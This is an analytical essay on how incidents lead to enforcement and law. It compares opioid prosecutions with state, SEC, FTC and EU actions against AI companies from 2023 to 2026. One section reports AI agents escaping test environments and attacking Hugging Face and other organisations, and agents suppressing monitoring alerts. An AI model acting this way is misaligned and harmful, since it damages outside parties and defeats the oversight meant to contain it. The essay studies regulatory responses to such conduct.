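Officials were paying attention to OxyContin before this case. In February 2000 the US Attorney in Maine warned the state's doctors about abuse of the drug, and in February 2001 the US Attorney in eastern Kentucky had more than 200 users and dealers arrested. The FDA strengthened the warning label that July. All three responses concerned misuse of the drug, not the way Purdue sold it.

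In *Ensuring That Death and Serious Injury Are More Than a Business Cost* (Brownlee, 2007), John Brownlee, the US Attorney for western Virginia, writes that the branch that ran the case against the company had three prosecutors and two support staff. The investigation took more than five years, nearly 600 subpoenas and almost 300 interviews, and Brownlee had to give other cases to colleagues and borrow state prosecutors. An office that size could not easily have done the same with another opioid manufacturer.

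It is sometimes said that opioid marketing did not become a lasting priority until a decade after the plea. The record of settlements mostly supports this, with some exceptions:

- In 2008 Cephalon paid $425 million over three drugs, one of them the fentanyl product Actiq. The case came from whistleblowers and was part of the off-label wave, so it is weak evidence of a new focus on opioids.
- Abrams and Wolfe trace the later surge to litigation that began around 2011, four years after the plea. Part of the apparent decade of neglect is therefore the usual delay between a suit and its settlement.
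- Public Citizen dates the continuing pattern of opioid litigation to at least 2016. The largest sums came in 2020 and 2021, when opioid cases made up $16.3 billion of the $20.1 billion that drug manufacturers agreed to pay.

Settlements therefore became common about nine years after the plea, but the regulatory attention that led to them began earlier. Abrams and Wolfe also suggest that the Trump administration's priorities and companies' wish to settle before a change of president contributed to the surge.

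Brownlee hoped the executives' guilty pleas would be a strong warning to others in the industry. The executives had pleaded guilty as responsible corporate officers, who can be convicted without proof that they knew of the wrongdoing. Charging them this way was the most unusual part of the case, and prosecutors rarely copied it. Abrams and Wolfe cite a 2022 study that found only six such cases against drug and device companies between 2000 and 2021. Brownlee's critics included a former US Attorney, who called the prosecution an unusual use of a prosecutor's discretion.

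Purdue's plea did not redirect prosecutors towards opioids, perhaps partly because they saw it as a case about misleading marketing. In 2007 the ABA Journal's *DOJ Targets Drug Marketing* described it as the latest of several prosecutions over misleading statements about drugs, and prosecutors went on to bring a growing number of such cases. The plea became a landmark in the history of opioids only after the scale of the epidemic was clear.

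The plea did not deter Purdue itself for long. Brownlee told the Senate that the company's payment equalled 90% of its OxyContin profit during the period of the offence. In November 2020 Purdue pleaded guilty again, this time to paying kickbacks to doctors and misleading the Drug Enforcement Administration, among other offences, in a settlement worth $8.3 billion.

### What separated the five

The TAP and Neurontin settlements count as one history here, because whistleblower suits produced both of them.

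| History | Harm | Could others reuse the legal theory? | Outsiders with a reason to bring cases | Bill already waiting | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide | Over 100 deaths within weeks | Only against a misleading label | Few | Yes, for five years | A new law in eight months |
| Thalidomide | Thousands of babies, nearly all abroad | There was no case to copy | None | Yes | A new law within about a year |
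| TAP and Neurontin | Overcharged health programmes and misled doctors | Yes, for any drug that Medicare or Medicaid paid for | Whistleblowers and states | Not needed | Hundreds of settlements, with a peak in 2013 |
| 23andMe | No known victims | Yes, until the FDA reclassified some tests | None | Not needed | A legal route to market |
| Purdue | Addiction and deaths nationwide | Yes, but proof took years | Few at first, then states and cities | None that Brownlee mentioned | Few opioid cases until about 2016, then the largest settlements on record |

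Neither the severity of the harm nor the existence of a reusable legal theory explains the number of later cases. The longest run of settlements involved mainly financial harm, while the thalidomide births led to a law but no American cases. Prosecutors had a reusable theory after Purdue's plea, but for years they made little use of it against other opioid manufacturers.

The presence of outsiders who could gain from bringing cases fits the record better. Whistleblowers and states kept bringing marketing cases regardless of what any one federal agency chose to examine first. The DOJ could still decline to join a whistleblower's suit, but it had to review far more cases than its own staff would have found alone. Whistleblower rewards were not enough on their own. Insiders at opioid companies could also earn them, yet none of the three largest opioid settlements, with Purdue in 2020, Johnson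 & Johnson in 2021 and Mallinckrodt in 2020, came from a whistleblower. State governments brought the Johnson & Johnson and Mallinckrodt cases after years of paying for treatment and policing.

There is less evidence about waiting bills. The Senate Judiciary Committee held its hearing on Purdue 11 days after the judge accepted the guilty pleas, so the case reached legislators quickly. But the only change to the law that Brownlee mentioned there was a proposal from defence lawyers that Congress consider removing the provision that had made the executives liable.

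## The record of AI enforcement, 2023 to 2026

State governments reached two of the three largest opioid settlements, and in 2026 they brought the most prominent American cases against AI companies. Federal agencies had begun AI enforcement earlier, soon after Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT, with cases against firms that made false claims about AI.

### False claims about AI

On 18 March 2024 the SEC announced its first settlements over "AI washing", which means exaggerating or inventing a product's use of AI. The investment adviser Delphia had told clients that its software used their personal data to learn which companies to invest in. Global Predictions had called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. The SEC found both claims false, and the firms paid a total of $400,000.

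The SEC's interest predated these cases. Delphia had admitted to SEC examiners in 2021 that it had never built the algorithm it advertised, and by December 2023 the agency's chair, Gary Gensler, was publicly warning companies against AI washing.

Over the next 13 months the SEC brought at least four similar cases, against the founder of the hiring start-up Joonko (June 2024), the investment firm Rimar Capital (October 2024), the restaurant software company Presto Automation (January 2025) and the founder of the shopping app Nate (April 2025). Federal prosecutors also charged the Joonko and Nate founders. The programme was still small. Three of the six cases fell in fiscal 2024, when the SEC brought 583 actions in all.

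The Nate case came after the change of president, and the SEC's new Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit took on AI fraud while the agency was dropping its crypto suits. The most likely reason for the difference is that lying to investors about AI is fraud under rules that hardly anyone disputes, whereas the crypto suits depended on a contested view of what counts as a security.

The FTC's best-known AI enforcement is Operation AI Comply, which it announced on 25 September 2024, but it had acted on AI before. In August 2023 it sued Automators, a firm that promised customers income from online shops run with AI, and that December it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years. Operation AI Comply comprised five cases:

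- DoNotPay had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its work matched a human lawyer's.
- Three companies had sold schemes for making money online, supposedly with the help of AI.
- Rytr had sold a writing tool that could generate customer reviews.

These cases were less tightly clustered than they look, because the FTC had already gone to court against one of the three schemes in June. Texas settled with Pieces Technologies over accuracy claims for its hospital software a week before the FTC's announcement, so it can't have been following the FTC's example, though both may have been responding to the same surge of AI marketing.

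The Rytr case differed from the others because the FTC objected to what customers could do with the product. It alleged that the tool filled reviews with details users had never supplied, so anyone who posted them would almost certainly be posting something false. Two of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented, arguing that the FTC was treating a tool with lawful uses as illegal because some people might misuse it. The settlement became final in December 2024 and barred Rytr from selling any review-writing service.

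Ferguson became chair a month later. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told the FTC to review earlier orders that burdened AI innovation, and in December 2025 the Commission set the Rytr order aside. It could do this by a vote because it had issued the order itself. But the CFTC had to ask a judge to lift its order against Gemini, and the judge refused. How long the order in a first case lasts can therefore depend on whether the agency settled the case in-house or in court.

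Under Ferguson, the FTC dropped one legal theory but kept pursuing false claims about AI. In April 2025, for example, it acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC put the detector's accuracy on general text at 53%.

### Letters, then lawsuits

A companion chatbot plays a friend, partner or invented character in long personal conversations. In 2024 a family sued Character.AI, alleging that its chatbots had drawn a boy into an exploitative relationship and reinforced the suicidal thoughts that led to his death. Several states then began to investigate the company, according to *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), from the Illinois Attorney General's Office.

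In August 2025, 44 state attorneys general wrote to the largest AI companies about chatbots that held sexual conversations with children. The attorneys general, in a letter co-led by the Illinois office, warned that companies would have to answer for any harm they knowingly caused. In September, the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they protected young users. In December, 42 attorneys general wrote to more than a dozen companies about chatbots that flatter users or feed their delusions.

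Kentucky sued Character.AI on 8 January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes the suit as the first chatbot harm case brought by a state.

| Date in 2026 | Authority | Company | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January | Kentucky | Character.AI | Suit under consumer protection and data privacy law |
| 5 May | Pennsylvania | Character.AI | Suit over unlicensed practice of medicine |
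| 1 June | Florida | OpenAI | Suit over deceptive practices, also naming its chief executive, Sam Altman |
| 9 July | Italy | Character.AI | Data protection fine |
| September | British Columbia | OpenAI | Suit over a school shooting |
| 14 October | Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia | OpenAI | Eight separate suits, mainly under consumer protection law |
| 14 October | 40 attorneys general | Character.AI | Notice to the bankruptcy court |
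| 17 November | Oregon | OpenAI | Suit over danger to teenagers, seeking at least $2 billion |
| 23 November | Oregon and other states | Character.AI | Objection to the auction of users' chats |

Twelve American states had sued by mid-November, and ten of those sued OpenAI. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), 42 states led by New York are also investigating OpenAI's record on safety and privacy.

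### What Kentucky's suit added

The states' interest in chatbots predates Kentucky's suit, which followed two national letters and several investigations. Kentucky itself had signed the August letter. Its data privacy law took effect on 1 January 2026, as CompliancePoint's *Kentucky AG Sues AI Chatbot Company* notes, and the state sued a week later. The new law probably influenced the date, but Kentucky also relied on consumer protection law and could have sued under that earlier.

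Signing the letter did not reliably predict which states would sue. At least eight of the 12 suing states had signed it, but most of the 44 signatories are not among the 12. Kansas, Montana and Oregon sued without having signed. Signing a letter takes an attorney general almost no work, so a letter with 44 names may represent less regulatory attention than one lawsuit.

Lawyers expected other states to copy the Kentucky case. Kentucky's main argument was that Character.AI told parents and children the service was safe and appropriate for minors and left out the dangers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. Kentucky also sued the founders, as The Record's *Kentucky sues Character.AI, alleging it harms children and violates data law* reports. Five months later, Florida similarly named Altman alongside OpenAI in what the Florida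 Attorney General's Office describes, in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), as the first state suit against the company.

The eight October suits also accuse a company of promising safety it did not provide, but the states could have taken that argument from a social media case. New Mexico sued Meta in 2023, arguing that the company told the public its platforms were safe for children when it knew they were not. A jury awarded $375 million, and in August 2026 a judge added $567 million. That month Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle the suits that 42 attorneys general had brought in 2023. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) describes the OpenAI suits as part of this shift in scrutiny from social media to AI.

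In Posner's terms, the Meta litigation raised both the odds of winning such a case and the value of a win. Its settlement may also have freed lawyers to start new cases. Kentucky's case, the first of its kind against a chatbot, had not reached a comparable result, so it could not have changed the odds much. The landmark case for the October suits was therefore probably the Meta litigation, which concerned a different technology.

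Pennsylvania instead sued Character.AI under its Medical Practice Act, which bars anyone without a licence from posing as a medical professional. The Shapiro Administration said that one of the company's chatbots had claimed to hold a state medical licence and supplied an invalid licence number. The suit was the first enforcement action from an investigation by the Department of State, which had set up a 12-member AI task force and a complaints line after the governor's budget address in February. Kentucky's suit may have drawn officials' attention to Character.AI, but its legal argument was of little use in a licensing case. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026) mentions both cases without linking them.

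Counting 11 further state suits in ten months also overstates how many times an authority decided to follow Kentucky. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the eight October suits share the same lawyers and contain large identical passages. If the eight count as one decision, there were four after Kentucky's, by Pennsylvania, Florida, the group of eight and Oregon.

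Elections may explain some of the timing. The eight states sued 20 days before the November vote, and six of them were electing attorneys general. But Oregon sued two weeks after the vote, in the same week that its attorney general launched a child safety initiative, so that suit looks like part of a local plan.

Kentucky's clearest contribution was evidence that other states could use. When Character.AI's owner filed for bankruptcy in October, 40 attorneys general told the court that any sale had to address child safety, age checks and privacy. Their notice relied on Kentucky's complaint for figures from the company's records, including more than 21.6 million US accounts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The other states might eventually have obtained the same figures through their own investigations, but Kentucky's complaint had already made them public.

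The bankruptcy drew in far more states than Kentucky's suit had. Character.AI had voluntarily restricted minors' access to some features, and the Illinois Attorney General's Office warned that a buyer could lift those restrictions. States that did not file risked losing their chance to influence the sale, and filing jointly took little effort.

In November they objected to the auction of the platform and its chat histories planned for 1 December. *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026) reports that more than 2.1 million of the accounts belonged to minors and that the buyer would not have to honour requests to delete data. The bankruptcy also makes Character.AI a poor target for further fines. That may have shifted later attention to OpenAI, although Florida had already targeted OpenAI four months before the bankruptcy.

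### Agents that left their test environments

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had left an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents ran on unreleased experimental OpenAI models. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office describes hundreds of agents working together over about two and a half days. OpenAI learned of the break-in only when Hugging Face told it. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

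These AI incidents were focusing events in Birkland's sense, since they were sudden and harmful and neither company planned them. The responses followed in this order:

| Date in 2026 | Response |
|---|---|
| 2 August | The European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models begin, under a timetable set in 2024 |
| August | California opens a formal investigation of OpenAI, and a coalition of 15 states demands answers from the company |
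| End of September | California serves a subpoena on OpenAI |
| October | The Commission sends information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 14 October | The eight states cite the incident in their chatbot suits, and Iowa adds a separate count over the testing of agents |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies |

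California, the 15 states and the Commission had all begun asking questions within 13 weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, before any authority had sued over the incident. Their attention therefore had a common cause, the incident itself, which is unusually easy to identify because OpenAI made it public. In the option backdating scandal, inquiries also began before any authority sued.

It is also unclear which case came first. The BBC described California's suit as apparently the first by a state over the incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). But a month earlier, Iowa had included a count on agent testing in a complaint mainly about ChatGPT's users. California's suit would be first if suits are classified by their main subject, while Iowa's might be if they are classified by legal claim.

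### California's suit

California filed a lawsuit 118 days after OpenAI's disclosure, much faster than the SEC's 25-month average, partly because OpenAI had already published accounts of the incident. The state also already had a relationship with the company. In 2025 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, was one of the officials who approved OpenAI's corporate restructuring in return for binding security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports Bonta's statement that his office had been involved with the incident from the start.

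The reputation theory predicts that an official who has publicly vouched for a company's safeguards will respond quickly, because the official will share the blame if they fail. Bonta therefore had a reason to act that most of the 15 states in the August coalition lacked, although *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, shows that the other states also acted.

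Bonta's complaint makes two legal claims. It accuses OpenAI of violating the state's Unfair Competition Law by promising strict control and constant oversight of its tests while ignoring or missing signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped. It also alleges a public nuisance, under an old doctrine against conduct that harms a whole community. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, bases this claim on the idea that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. California wants a judge to order changes in OpenAI's practices, impose civil penalties and make the company give up profits from the conduct.

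Other states could copy the deception claim more easily than the public nuisance claim, since nearly all of them have similar consumer laws and OpenAI made its promises to everyone. Public nuisance is less predictable. California's courts accepted it against makers of lead paint, while Oklahoma's highest court rejected it in 2021 against Johnson & Johnson over opioids. A win in San Francisco would therefore give attorneys general in other states little indication of their own chances.

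OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said that since July OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened safeguards, among other steps (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The objection has some force, because Anthropic is also based in San Francisco and its model attacked more organisations than OpenAI's did. California could answer that it had a specific agreement with OpenAI and evidence that OpenAI had missed warnings. It had also served a subpoena on OpenAI. If California now sues Anthropic on the same grounds, that would be a follow-on case in the full sense, though it would still be partly explained by both companies having incidents in the same summer.

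Bonta's complaint also cited OpenAI's own disclosure in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. When a lab publishes its failures, it is easier for regulators to build a case, much as the FTC could enforce the promises in websites' privacy notices after GeoCities. Other labs may respond by publishing less, which would leave authorities with fewer incidents to find.

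### The European Commission's first test

The EU's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. It can request documents, evaluate models and propose fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly worldwide sales.

Euronews first reported the inquiry in mid-October, in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). As of 4 December, Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it had sent information requests and was assessing the replies. Formal proceedings would be the first under the Act's rules for these models and could take years.

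The main dispute is whether the Act applies to the incidents. The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. The agents escaped during testing, so the companies can argue that they had no duties under the Act yet. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers contest the Act's reach on such grounds.

Several counterarguments are available to the Commission:

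- The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did reach real companies. But the Act defines such testing as a planned trial outside a laboratory, intended to gather data. An escape is hard to fit into that definition.
- Commission guidelines from 2025 treat further development of a model by its provider as part of the same model's life. If the agents ran on a further-trained version of a model already on sale, the Commission could say that the duties already applied. This is probably its best argument, but it depends on technical facts about each model.
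- The companies already sold other powerful models and had to assess the risks those posed. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The difficulty is showing that a duty attached to one model covers an experiment on another.

Another problem is that OpenAI disclosed its incident 12 days before the Commission's powers began. The duties were already in force, but a company could object to a fine for conduct that ended before the Commission could impose one. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show failures that continued into August, such as inadequate safeguards or incomplete reporting.

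The AI Office's capacity is a separate constraint. The office has 36 evaluators. If two formal investigations each occupied six of them, 24 would be left for every other model on the European market. Investigations also need staff other than evaluators, and the Act lets the Commission bring in outside experts. But an office this small may have to neglect other models to investigate two leading labs, as the FBI neglected white-collar crime after 2001.

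The first cases will therefore raise the office's attention to escaped agents almost by definition, since they will take up much of its capacity. Whether that attention lasts after the cases end will depend on hiring. If the Commission expands the evaluation staff to handle the two investigations, the new evaluators will still be there afterwards, an effect that a count of follow-on cases would not include.

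### How the three runs of cases compare

| | False claims about AI | Harm to chatbot users | Escaped agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early formal action | FTC, August 2023; SEC, March 2024 | Kentucky, January 2026 | Iowa's count, October 2026; California, November 2026 |
| Attention beforehand | SEC examinations from 2021 and a public warning | A death in 2024, state investigations and two national letters | Company disclosures and investigations by California and the EU |
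| Follow-on cases | At least four at the SEC by April 2025, and several at the FTC | Eleven state suits in ten months, from about four decisions | None yet, with two EU investigations in preparation |
| Spread between authorities | SEC, FTC, federal prosecutors and Texas | Twelve states, Italy and British Columbia | California, Iowa and the European Commission |
| Durability | Survived a change of president, except the Rytr order | No final ruling against a chatbot company, and one defendant is bankrupt | Too recent to judge |

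The number of follow-on cases depended heavily on how many authorities could enforce the same law. In the United States, each of the 50 state attorneys general can decide whether to sue a company for deceiving the state's residents. Only the European Commission can enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, so winning a case could change how it treats other labs but can't lead national authorities to bring similar cases.

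The American suits are also harder to end through one change of leadership. Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued in October are Republicans, while the attorneys general of California, Oregon and Arizona are Democrats. A new president can redirect the SEC but does not control state officials of either party.

Most of the American cases rest on what companies promised. This helped the cases spread, but it also limits what they can achieve, because a company can reduce its exposure by promising less without making its product safer. The states suing OpenAI are asking for more than honest advertising. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), some want courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can demonstrate that they are aligned with human values. Even a judge who finds that OpenAI misled parents may hesitate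 to order that under a consumer protection law.

OpenAI will probably argue, as Meta did, that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's output as speech, and that the people harmed were already in crisis. The eight October complaints will put largely the same evidence before eight state courts. If the courts disagree, researchers could compare what attorneys general do after a win and after a loss, with the same defendant and most of the same allegations. Differences between state laws would complicate the comparison, but it would still test the precedent theory more cleanly than any of the cases so far, because all eight states decided to sue before any court had ruled.

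## How AI incidents turn into law

The states that sued Character.AI and OpenAI relied mainly on consumer laws that predate chatbots. Legislators can also respond to an AI incident by passing a new law, sometimes before any authority has brought a case. It is hard to say how often this happens, because the main records of AI incidents come from news reports, and journalists cover some kinds of harm much more than others.

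### What the databases count

Three public databases collect AI incidents: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository, and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. They define an incident differently. The AI Incident Database includes any alleged harm or near harm that involves an AI system. The OECD's definition requires actual harm (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*), and its monitor lists potential dangers separately as hazards.

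The OECD's monthly count of AI incidents and hazards rose from about 20 in 2018 to a peak of 844 in early 2024, according to *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025). That increase does not prove that AI became more dangerous, because such a count depends on how much people use AI, how often each use causes harm, and how likely anyone is to report it, as *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains. If use quadruples, harm per use halves, and journalists become twice as likely to report each case, the database shows four times as many incidents, although total harm has only doubled and each use has become safer.

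Even for a narrow question, the trend can depend heavily on what is counted. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Of the twelve, six concerned individual people, three were reports of safety tests, and three described larger groups. The estimated number of harms rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, mainly because of the three entries about larger groups. A legislator could therefore hear that the problem had grown threefold, sixfold or at least 5,000-fold, all with some basis in the same database.

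The number of articles attached to an incident in the AI Incident Database is a poor measure of publicity, because it depends partly on how long volunteers search. A few volunteers have submitted hundreds of reports each. In *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), one of them says they stop searching when new articles add nothing interesting or when they run out of time. A test of whether press coverage drives regulators would need a separate count of that coverage.

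### How often a regulator acts

The largest study of what happens after incidents is *When AI Fails, What's Next?* by Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), who used a language model to extract and sort the responses reported in 9,705 entries from all three databases. They found action by a regulator or government in about 17% of both the AIAAIC entries (251 of 1,478) and the OECD entries (1,209 of 7,027). A broader category that adds courts and police covered 33.5% to 44.6% of the entries that had a response to classify, depending on the database. That category includes private lawsuits and the arrest of criminals who used AI, so it is a poor measure of what regulators do.

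The 17% could be too low because the study used one article per entry, usually the first that the database linked to the incident. That article could not mention an inquiry that a regulator opened six months later. Agencies often take years to act, so the study probably missed many responses.

The study's figure could also be too high. Journalists are more likely to write about an incident once a regulator is involved, and sometimes the regulator's action is the news. For example, the AI Incident Database's entry on the ChatGPT data breach of March 2023 is based on an article about the order that Italy's data protection authority issued ten days after the breach. Although the breach came first, it might never have entered the database without the order. The study also counted announced plans as responses, whether or not anyone carried them out.

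These findings do not show how often incidents lead to new laws, because the study grouped new statutes with investigations and fines. The rate is probably far below 17%, since a single agency can open an inquiry, while a statute has to pass a legislature.

Richards and colleagues examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database and found 48 with at least one report that the editors had tagged as a response. The editors meant the tag for official statements by the companies responsible, but only five of the 163 tagged reports were such statements. Most of the others recorded demands from victims, campaigners and legislators, or comments that journalists had obtained from a company.

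The most useful finding is that incidents in which nobody knows who built or used the system made up 9.4% of all incidents but 29% of those with a tagged response. About 80% of them involved deepfakes, meaning realistic fake images, video or audio of real people. Incidents in which one known company both built and ran the system made up 45% of all incidents but 33% of those with responses. These shares are rough because they are based on only 48 incidents, but they suggest that public demand for new rules is strongest where there is no company to sue.

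The third study, *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026), checked 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 against nine provisions from the EU's AI Act, the EU's data protection law and a voluntary American framework. In 77.1% of incidents, it found no sign that the company had monitored its system after release, which the AI Act will require for high-risk systems. Among incidents that would require a serious-incident report under the Act, 82.9% showed no sign of one.

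These findings do not show that companies broke the law, because the Act's duties for high-risk systems had not begun when the incidents happened. The coding also relied on keywords in press reports, which rarely describe a company's internal procedures. One of the paper's main results follows partly from its method. Incidents that companies discovered themselves were coded as compliant with the monitoring rule 87.5% of the time, against 5.3% for the rest, but how a company discovered the incident was one of the criteria for compliance.

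Outsiders such as journalists, users and researchers discovered 95% of the incidents in the study, so a regulator that waited for companies to come forward would have missed nearly all of them. In 57.5% of incidents, someone recalled, suspended or removed the system, usually after outside pressure. These withdrawals may be one reason so few incidents go further, because they remove the most obvious target.

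### The Grok images and the nudification ban

One AI incident has already led to a law. Around the turn of 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, generated thousands of nude images of real people, including minors, without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) describes an international outcry. Within the year, the EU had banned AI systems that make such images.

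| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Italy's data protection authority restricts Clothoff, an app that makes fake nude images |
| 19 November 2025 | The European Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package that simplifies and delays parts of the AI Act |
| Winter 2025–26 | Grok produces the images, and regulators begin investigations |
| Before May 2026 | Members of the European Parliament propose adding a ban on "nudifier" systems |
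| 7 May 2026 | Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agree on the package with the ban in it |
| 8 July 2026 | The EU institutions sign the regulation |
| 27 July 2026 | The regulation enters into force |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban begins to apply |

The dates of the legislation come mostly from ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026). The package was meant partly to postpone the AI Act's first large set of high-risk duties, which was due to start on 2 August, so legislators needed to finish it by the summer. The scandal broke while they were working on it. The same good timing helped the American drug laws after sulfanilamide and thalidomide. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) welcomed a deal reached only five months after the proposal.

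Grok is probably why the ban was in the package. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* announcement of its negotiating position presents the ban as new, and Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reports that the agreement followed global outrage over Grok. But sexual deepfakes were already a familiar problem. In 2023 an investigation began in the Spanish town of Almendralejo after someone used an AI app to make girls in ordinary photographs appear naked. Some members of Parliament might have proposed a ban anyway, though perhaps not in a bill about delaying the Act. In the European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement, Michael McNamara, one of its lead negotiators, justified the ban by its effect on real people, "overwhelmingly women", without tying it to one product.

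An enforcement case played at most a small part in the ban. Italy's order against Clothoff was the first of its kind, and lawyers might expect such an action to set an agenda, but the Commission's package appeared the following month and the ban came only after the Grok scandal. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) says that Grok drew regulatory investigations. But Parliament and the Council agreed on the ban within about four months of the outcry, and investigations of large companies rarely finish that quickly. The scandal explains both the investigations and the ban better than either explains the other.

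The wording of the ban also reflects the incident. A law against apps made for undressing people would have missed Grok, which is a general chatbot with an image tool. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026), the agreement covers systems sold for that purpose or without reasonable safety measures to prevent it. A provider can therefore break the law through what its customers do with a product that has many lawful uses. Two FTC commissioners rejected a similar argument in the Rytr case, and the agency later set that order aside. The EU rule is in a statute, so a single agency cannot reverse it by a vote. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

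Passing the EU's ban on nudification apps does not guarantee that countries will enforce it. The ban began to apply on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026), but a week earlier 81 members of the European Parliament had complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce it. Those countries could bring no cases next year for reasons unrelated to how much they care about the subject.

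### Chains that are open, and chains that stopped

The case of a school in Westfield, New Jersey, shows more clearly how people can want a law because enforcement is impossible. In October 2023 the school learned that AI-generated nude images of its students had been circulating. Police investigated but could not recover any images. The US Justice Department said existing law on child sexual abuse material covered such images, but could not point to any prosecutions for AI-made ones. A 14-year-old student and her mother lobbied lawmakers in Washington, New Jersey promised to draft a law, and two members of Congress reintroduced a bill against sharing fake intimate images. The campaigners' best argument was the lack of a case, just as the FDA's had been the weak charge against the makers of the sulfanilamide elixir.

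One unresolved case began when ChatGPT falsely told a Norwegian man that he had killed two of his sons and gone to prison for 21 years. The advocacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on his behalf and demanded a fine, arguing that EU rules require personal data to be accurate. Popchanovska and colleagues found no decision in the database records. OpenAI has since changed ChatGPT so that it searches the news when someone asks about a person, which reduces the harm but doesn't settle the legal question. A ruling could set a standard for every chatbot that invents facts about people, though few people outside Norway will notice if the complaint lapses.

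Courts handle some AI incidents under existing rules. When two New York lawyers filed a brief with cases that ChatGPT had made up, a federal judge fined them and their firm $5,000. Judges in Utah and California have also punished lawyers for invented citations. Courts already had the power to sanction false filings, so the harm created little need for a new statute, although similar incidents kept happening.

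Other AI incidents never reach any authority. In early 2023, readers found errors in articles that the technology site CNET had produced with AI. CNET corrected more than half of its AI-written stories and its owner paused the programme, but within weeks CNET was reportedly preparing to use the tool again. The databases record no legal or financial consequences. Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting racist messages within a day of its release in 2016, which led only to a company blog post. In both cases the harm was embarrassing, spread thinly over many readers, and easy for the company to stop.

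### Whether incidents should drive policy

Supporters of learning from incidents point to older technologies. *Risky Artificial Intelligence* (Lupo, 2023) reviews how accidents shaped the rules for cars, aircraft, chemicals and oil platforms. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain moved responsibility for offshore safety from its energy ministry to a separate safety regulator, so that officials in charge of production no longer oversaw safety. The international aviation body set language standards for pilots and air traffic controllers after studying seven accidents that killed 1,460 people between 1976 and 2001.

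Lupo argues that the weak points of complex technologies are hard to see. Companies protect their designs as trade secrets, and nobody can foresee every way a system will interact with its users, so an accident may be the first reliable evidence a regulator gets. An accident also creates political will, which evidence alone seldom does. Lupo found that none of 108 sets of ethical guidelines for AI created a proper system for analysing incidents, and only three mentioned investigating them.

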